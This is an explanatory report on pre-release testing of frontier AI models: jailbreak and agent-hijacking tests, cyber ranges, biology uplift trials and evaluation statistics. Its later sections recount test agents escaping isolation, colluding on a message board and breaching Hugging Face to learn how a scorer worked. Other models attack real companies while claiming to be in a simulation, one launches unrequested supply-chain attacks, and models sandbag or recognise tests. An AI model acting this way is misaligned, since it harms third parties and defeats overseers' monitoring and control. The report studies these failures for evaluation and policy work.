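Tests with safeguards on measure what an ordinary user could get from the product. Developers can use them to see whether their filters work and where to repair them. But they're a poor guide to how dangerous the model would be without its filters, because a dangerous model with excellent filters might look harmless until someone publishes a new jailbreak.

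CAISI used both set-ups in the GLM-5.2 assessment. For comparison, it measured the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with "system-level" safeguards (separate filters that the developer places around the model) switched off. For the safeguard tests, it used the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their filters on. Tests described as "without safeguards" often remove only some of them. In the capability runs, CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place, which may have lowered their scores.

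A single safeguard score can mislead, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing an exploit for a known flaw, without any openly criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models on the capability tests, scoring 21.4% on the exploit benchmark against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. However, a weaker model that does the work can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. Users can also download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals altogether, so its safeguard results only describe how easily someone could misuse it through prompts.

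In 2024 both institutes got past Claude's safeguards fairly easily. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, publicly available jailbreaks worked in most of US AISI's tests, and UK AISI's mix of public and private jailbreaks worked routinely. Because a developer may have other defences, such as monitoring accounts, the institutes said the results did not show how risky the model was.

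Since then CAISI has tried to measure how much work an attack takes. A fixed list of known attacks makes a model look safer than it is, because a determined attacker will adapt. CAISI therefore built a system that invents attacks, keeps the ones that work best and improves them, as NIST (2026) described in a March update on its AI work. The system targets agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or document that the agent reads. The number of attempts before an attack succeeds is a rough measure of how hard the model is to break. NIST also revealed that developers waive their terms of service in their agreements with it, so that CAISI can try jailbreaks.

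### Judging the risk

The 2024 reports included a disclaimer that the results did not indicate whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. Developers made the release decision for the models the institutes tested, and this still seems to be the case under CAISI's agreements.

Most large developers use a written framework to decide whether to release a model. They set capability thresholds in advance, test each model against them and add safeguards if it crosses one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry group whose members have all published frameworks covering advanced cyber threats.

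The thresholds are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that a company should state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then pair each capability threshold with a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet, and pause if it can't meet that standard. Every company scored below 25% on stating the risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The study covers what companies promise in writing, and some may be more careful in practice.

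OpenAI announced in September, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that its latest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this as being able, with suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company strengthened its protections and released the model. The security company Irregular tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra did much better than the comparison model, but that neither solved any of the hardest challenges. The two findings are compatible because "many well-protected systems" doesn't mean all of them. But a company that had based its threshold on the hardest challenges could have concluded from the same tests that Astra fell short.

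### Cyber: from single tasks to whole networks

Capture-the-flag tasks are cheap to run and easy to mark, but the best models now solve nearly all of them. UK AISI's six longest timed tasks would each take an expert eight to twelve hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate how long a task they could handle.

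Each of those tasks also tests only a few skills. A real intruder has to get from one machine to the next, find passwords, recover from dead ends and remember what worked. To test these skills together, UK AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

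In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI published results for GPT-5.5 and for a later version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Reported | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
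|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |

Cooling Tower, UK AISI's other range, includes industrial control equipment. The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary computer network there, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

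With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could partly be luck. UK AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 has also changed slightly. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from Digital Watch, gives two of ten, based on an earlier UK report. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, since no model had finished it before. It also means a test of an early version can be out of date before the product is released, even if the name hasn't changed.

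These ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts with access, nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. UK AISI plans to use ranges with active defenders. It will also need them to tell the strongest models apart, because undefended networks will soon be too easy.

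UK AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra examined what the model would do without being told to attack. The test used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software, who look after code that many other products depend on. The attacks harmed nothing real, but in some other tests that year agents reached live systems.

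A capability score couldn't have predicted this result, because a model that can attack won't necessarily do so. The result also doesn't prove that Astra behaves worse than Sol in general. Socket describes a different simulation, covering 54,218 tasks, in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. A model's behaviour seems to depend heavily on the situation evaluators put it in.

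### Biology: from knowledge to laboratory work

In 2024 the new Claude performed well below human experts on questions about laboratory protocols, cloning and scientific figures, and about as well as them on reading tables. Since then, models have overtaken PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

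Question tests are most useful when models do badly. A model that can't answer basic questions probably can't guide anyone through an experiment. Once a model outscores experts, a few more correct answers add almost no evidence that it can, because much of laboratory work is practical skill that people learn by doing. US AISI made this point in its 2024 report and suggested experiments with people in real laboratories. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a related change at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds question tests. Its team now tries to measure whether a model "meaningfully expand[s] harmful biological capabilities", which is harder than testing whether it knows biology.

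The largest public experiment of this kind is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It was designed to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with other available means. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

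In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. The trial found no evidence that AI turned novices into capable virologists, but so few people completed the sequence that it couldn't have detected a modest effect.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made participants about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. A modest benefit seems plausible and a very large one for novices seems unlikely, at least with those models.

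Models have improved since mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to be public. The trial also does not show how much a model might help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills but may lack knowledge of a particular pathogen. The results were published in February 2026, more than six months after the tested models came out, and a developer is unlikely to delay a release for that long. Evaluators who have only a few weeks will have to rely on questions, expert judgement and the results of any earlier trials.

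In biology safeguard tests, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. But CAISI's benchmark doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so a confident, detailed answer that is useless to an attacker would still count as a safeguard failure.

### Chemistry

Evaluators have published very little about chemical weapons risk. In March 2026, NIST listed chemistry as one of the three fields in which CAISI coordinates national security tests, but did not publish results or describe the tasks. The 2024 joint tests did not cover chemistry. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tested safeguards for cyber and biology but not for chemistry, although its general science benchmarks include some academic chemistry problems.

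UK AISI has published a little more. Its trends report compares models with PhD-level experts at writing one laboratory protocol in chemistry and two in biology, but it combines the two fields in its main finding, that models now do better than the experts. Good results on written tasks leave the same doubt as in biology, and there seems to be no published chemistry trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. Some information is probably withheld deliberately, because a list of the tasks a model does well could help a poisoner. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI tests chemistry thoroughly in secret or barely tests it.

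## What tests before release can miss

A careful test can still miss a risk because evaluators ran too few trials, had too little time, or didn't set out to measure it. Some risks also emerge only after the test.

### Small samples

Suppose evaluators make 300 attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and every attempt fails. The safeguards may still be imperfect. If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

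(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n independent trials succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials with no successes, the upper bound is 1%. If people then made a million attempts on the released model, the test result would be compatible with as many as 10,000 successes. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, evaluators would need about 3 million trials with no successes.

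When some attempts succeed, evaluators can estimate both a lower and an upper limit for the true success rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for an exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower limit is about 7%, the success rate at which evaluators would see three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is about 65%, the rate at which they would see three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

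Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on UK AISI's simulated company network, and the newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates, about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, overlap heavily.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula for error bars that works well only with large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that on small tests it usually makes results look more certain than they are. If a model never fails, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, even after only a few trials. Bowyer and colleagues also consider the Clopper–Pearson interval somewhat too wide and prefer alternatives, one of which would still give a very wide range for three in ten, roughly 11% to 60%.

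All these formulas assume independent trials, but test prompts are often variations on a few ideas. If the 300 attempts were 30 rewordings of each of ten tricks, and rewordings of the same trick always succeeded or failed together, evaluators would have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 26% instead of 1%.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers three trials in which young children had repeated dental treatments and none had a related side effect. Without any side effects, the researchers couldn't estimate how strongly results from the same child were correlated, so they calculated the bound under three assumptions about this correlation. Evaluators could do the same when a safeguard test turns up no failures.

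The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 attempts were in Spanish, the upper bound on the failure rate in Spanish is about 10%. A clean result also depends on how well evaluators recognise failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a finding of no harm. An automatic marker that misses politely worded dangerous answers will report a clean test whatever the sample size.

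### Rare failures and real attackers

Even a tiny failure rate matters when a model has many users. If each query had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 300 queries would find no harmful answers 99.7% of the time, but a million queries would almost certainly produce at least one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

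Researchers have used small tests to forecast the risk across a much larger number of queries. They measured how likely the model was to produce harmful content in response to each test query, even if it usually refused, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding which failures to fix, but a factor of ten is a large margin of error when the failure is dangerous.

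The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same pool and that attackers don't adapt, but real attackers abandon prompts that fail and copy ones that work. If one prompt in 1,000 always gets past a model's safeguards, evaluators who pick 300 at random will probably miss it. Once somebody posts that prompt online, anyone can use it, and the average failure rate in testing is no longer a good guide to how often the safeguards will fail in use.

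Attackers may also be able to choose settings that the evaluators didn't try. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to a single prompt at two levels of "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They saw no harmful answers at the lower temperature and four at the higher one.

Running more trials helps detect failures that happen by chance, but halving the upper bound on the failure rate takes twice as many trials without a failure. A few days of work by people who are good at finding jailbreaks may reveal more of the failures a skilled attacker could cause than another 10,000 random prompts would.

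### Weak elicitation

Recent experiments show how far a capability score can fall below a model's real ability. In a UK AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token budgets than usual. They also let the models submit many answers to the same task and summarise earlier work when their context window filled up. The table compares average scores at the usual budget, or at the top of the usual range, with average scores at the larger budget.

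| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
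| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software benchmarks already had large budgets, which may be why they gained so little.

Token caps are most worrying in cyber tests. UK AISI tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, 20 times the cap on its timed tasks. Newer models also solved harder tasks when they had large token budgets, so a fixed cap can hide more and more of the progress between generations.

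On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when models got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback without extra work, because they can see whether a break-in worked. Somebody trying to grow a virus might wait days to learn that a step had failed, so the same model could be more useful to a hacker.

Raising a model's budget improves its results on some tasks more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that models solved more of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, as their budgets grew, though the benefit was very uneven. On a benchmark for defenders investigating an attack, the extra spending often went to more searches after the model had already missed the important clue. If this pattern holds more widely, a small test budget will understate a model's usefulness to attackers more than its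 usefulness to defenders.

Outside evaluators also have limited time. A developer can give them a few days with a model that the public will use for months, while building better tools for it. McFadyen and colleagues varied the number of tokens but not the number of days, so their results don't show how much a longer access window would add. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that evaluators may use less computing power, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will.

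More testing helps because each improvement in method raises the minimum capability that evaluators can establish. They can also publish scores at several budgets to show whether the model was still improving when they stopped. If scores level off as the budget grows, the model may have reached its limit, or the evaluators' software may just handle long tasks badly.

### Changes after the test

Even a perfect test covers only one version of a model in one set-up. Suppose evaluators find that a model can't finish a long attack because it loses track of what it has tried. Six months after release, the developer adds a memory that lasts from one session to the next. The model is the same, but the reason it failed is gone, so the earlier result is now weak evidence of what the product can do.

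Likewise, an earlier test result stops being reliable when another change could remove whatever made the model fail or the safeguard work.

| Change | Earlier capability result | Earlier safeguard result |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint of the model | May be too low | Needs repeating |
| New tools or longer memory | May be too low, especially for long tasks | Doesn't cover new routes, such as instructions hidden in a file |
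| Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) | May be too low in the subject of that training | May no longer hold, because training can weaken refusals |
| Changed filters | Still holds if evaluators tested without filters | Needs repeating |
| Integration into another product | Covers the model but not the whole product | Covers only the safeguards that the product keeps |

A model's success on a capability test usually remains informative for longer than a failure, since giving a model more tools is unlikely to make it less capable. The opposite is often true of safeguards. A jailbreak that worked in the test may stop working after the developer fixes the problem, but a test that found no jailbreaks can become outdated as soon as somebody invents a new one, even if the product has not changed.

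The effects of integration are especially hard to anticipate. Rao and colleagues point out that the many components around a model, including servers, tools and filters, give attackers more targets. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that people change their behaviour in response to a system and find uses that its makers didn't intend. The paper's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016.

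More testing before release can cover changes that the developer has already planned. If a memory feature is due in three months, evaluators can test the model with a prototype, but they can't test a product that another company hasn't designed yet. Somebody has to test again after a change like that, so they need to know that it has happened.

### Tests that models recognise

Models can often tell when they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The results imply that the best model would pick out the test about 89% of the time, and the weakest about 76%, if given one record of each kind, compared with 50% by chance. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

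This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they notice tests without prompting or behave differently when they do. Reading a model's reasoning for comments such as "this looks like a test" won't settle the question either. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than its predecessor at identifying tests when asked, yet mentioned them less often on its own.

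If a model does behave differently when it recognises a test, the results could be wrong in either direction. The model might behave well because the situation looks like a test, or badly because a simulation seems to have no real consequences. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Success without cheating is still good evidence that the model can do the task, but good behaviour in an obvious test is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

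A test that the model can recognise isn't always misleading. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If users will bring the same odd-looking tasks to the released model, those tasks should arouse the same suspicion in use, so the test still represents real use. An artificial-looking computer environment is a bigger problem because the model won't encounter it after release.

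Repeating a recognisable test won't fix this, because the result becomes more precise but may still be wrong. More realistic tests would help, and Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Readers could then give less weight to reassuring results from tests that most models can identify.

### Harms outside the test

A model can pass every federal test for cyber, biological and chemical risks and still reveal private information, help a fraudster or give bad medical advice. Broader tests could address some of these risks. For example, evaluators can check, before anyone relies on a model, whether it reveals personal data.

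Other harms appear only across many conversations. In an invented example, ten employers use separate reviewers to screen job applications, and each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. The chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is one in 10 billion. If all ten employers switch to the same model, which also has a 10% error rate, and it makes the same mistakes for every employer, that chance could be as high as 10%. Each employer's error rate is unchanged, so an evaluator who measured only the model's error rate would miss the difference.

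Risks also depend on how staff use a system. A hospital's system might suggest the right dose 99 times in 100, which is safe enough if a pharmacist checks every suggestion. If tired night staff start accepting suggestions without checking them, the wrong dose reaches a patient. Evaluators could discover this only by studying how the staff work. Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon. They also note that most tests examine models in isolation, so problems that arise when several AI systems interact are easy to miss.

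People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants, because the rate of false alarms differed between racial groups. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, under which a given score should mean the same thing for each group. Running the tool on more cases wouldn't have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which standard mattered.

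More testing of the model alone can't reveal harms that depend on how many organisations use it or how their staff respond to it. A trial in one hospital before a wider launch would reveal some of these harms, but finding the rest requires measuring what happens in use.

### Why test anyway

Defenders of testing before release can reply that a capability test is useful even if it doesn't predict harm, because it establishes the minimum precautions a model needs before anyone is hurt. If evaluators see a model break into a realistic network, the developer knows that the model needs strong safeguards, whatever else the test missed.

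This argument is strong for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Weak elicitation and later improvements mostly lead evaluators to underestimate capability, so they rarely undermine a finding that a model is dangerous. A false alarm is possible if the model cheated or the practice network was too easy, but evaluators can check for both before release.

Failing a test for a dangerous capability isn't good evidence that a model is harmless. Developers can allow for this by requiring safeguards when a model gets close to a dangerous level of capability, before it has clearly reached it. As a result, some harmless models will be restricted unnecessarily, and legitimate users, such as security researchers, will have some requests refused.

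## Models that act in the world before release

Executive Order 14409 gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to outside partners. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the unpublished framework encourages developers to share covered models as close to public release as possible. By then, a developer may have trained, tested and used a model for months.

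In August 2026, Anthropic revealed an internal model called Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company has no plans to release it. CAISI could test such a model if Anthropic offered it, but NIST has published no term requiring Anthropic to do so.

Safeguards can also be weaker before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, ending in April 2026, the company's contractors used models without the filters that protected the public versions. This doesn't mean that any contractor asked for help with a weapon. But a test of the public product would have found working filters and missed their absence from the contractors' chats.

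In several cases that came to light in 2026, models under test broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, as is usual in capability tests, and the test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale the same week.

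The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

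Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on July 13, two days after they entered its production systems, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. On July 16 it published *Security incident disclosure*, which attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but didn't identify the owner. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

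OpenAI linked its agents to the activity at Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after they reached the company's production systems, and told Hugging Face the same day. It disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. By July 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed, a White House official said in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). OpenAI's list of key events doesn't give a date for telling the government.

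Nine days understates the delay, because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The news didn't reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the research network | Traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
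| July 5 | Agents in administrator-level control of a shared software server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the rebuilt server | Began stopping the test, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee complained in a July 31 letter that OpenAI had failed to detect and disrupt the activity in real time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) places the failure earlier, and the table supports that reading. The alerts in June and July worked, but the people who answered them treated the agents' behaviour as a contained security problem and didn't ask what the same agents might do next.

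A government test before release probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the main model wasn't due to be released. A capability test of GPT-5.6 Sol could have shown that the model was able to carry out such an attack, but not that it would do so without instructions. Monitoring customers wouldn't have helped either, because the agents weren't customers.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that might have caught them. The monitors read the reasoning that models write out as they work, and OpenAI ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring already knowing about the incident. Still, monitors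 that only alert staff could have run without spoiling the test, because they don't block any answers.

### Anthropic's tests and a British one

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. It began on July 23 and by the next day had found three cases of a Claude model breaking into a real organisation, as it explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in environments run by Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

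In the most damaging case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

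The earliest of these breaches happened in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew. The company notified the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything. The account doesn't mention telling the government.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The first review had missed the records of it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers to him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. That seems fair for the systems it had at the time, because Anthropic had the evidence in its files but started looking for it only after a competitor's failure became public.

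Anthropic has since tested which safeguards might have caught the first three cases. The filters on Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three, and its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. This failure also matters for OpenAI, whose plans rely heavily on the same kind of monitor.

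Testing before release did no better. Anthropic's own audits did not reveal the risk of misbehaviour this serious, even though they involved far more access than a government tester is likely to get. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within its limits. A short government test of capability would have been even less likely to include one.

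A government test can itself put a model in contact with real systems. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was again running without its cyber safeguards, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The government test did reveal the behaviour, but only by exposing the outside world to it. Sealed practice networks avoid that danger, but they show less directly how a model behaves around real people outside the test.

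### Faults in the model and faults in the test

Each breach needed both a way out of the test and a model that used it, and the two need different fixes. Closing an internet connection protects everyone from that particular test, but the same model may later work for a customer whose network has a similar vulnerability.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure in the test than a failure of the models, because the models had said they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement and conceded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

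Anthropic had rerun the Mythos 5 case from various points, changing the evidence in front of the model each time. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but did little to change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes two faults in the models: they tended to read evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented the Opus breach but not the Mythos one.

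Even the internal model's decision to stop deserves little credit. In most reruns it kept going.

Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly in this experiment, that the environment was simulated.

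At OpenAI, the test set-up had obvious faults. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find answers online, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they got them.

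A hard task doesn't excuse an attack on a third party, however, and some agents that found the message board declined to take part. Training also contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI found that one of the prototype's training runs had rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings to get around broken tasks, and that such probing became more common as the run went on. A model can therefore keep a fault it learned from a flawed training environment even after engineers repair the environment.

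### Monitoring inside the companies

The main protection in this period is still the developer's own monitoring. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors to run whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For models of Astra's class, the requirement also covers all other tool use, internal or external. If an alert is among the most severe, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This pause rule would have made the June 27 decision to let the test continue much harder.

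In August, OpenAI was still extending the monitors and building a system to shut down tests when nobody answers an alert. Anthropic has added monitoring, strengthened its test environments and set conditions for outside companies that run its models without cyber safeguards. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Both companies report these changes themselves, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

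Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI describes significant cost and delay to its research. A company that expects its competitors to keep training has a reason to keep such pauses short, which is an argument for rules that apply to all of them.

### The law in California

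California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers internal use directly. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

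These duties are limited. The law doesn't prescribe a test, require an outside examiner or let the state stop internal use. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The known harm from the 2026 breaches was far smaller, so a developer could conclude that the breaches fell below the threshold. It would be more sensible to treat them as a warning about what a more capable model might do. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't see how carefully companies carry out the assessments.

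### Outsiders inside the companies

In September, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other organisations partly fulfil that promise. Evaluators working inside a company could examine a prototype that will never be released, which a test tied to a launch would miss.

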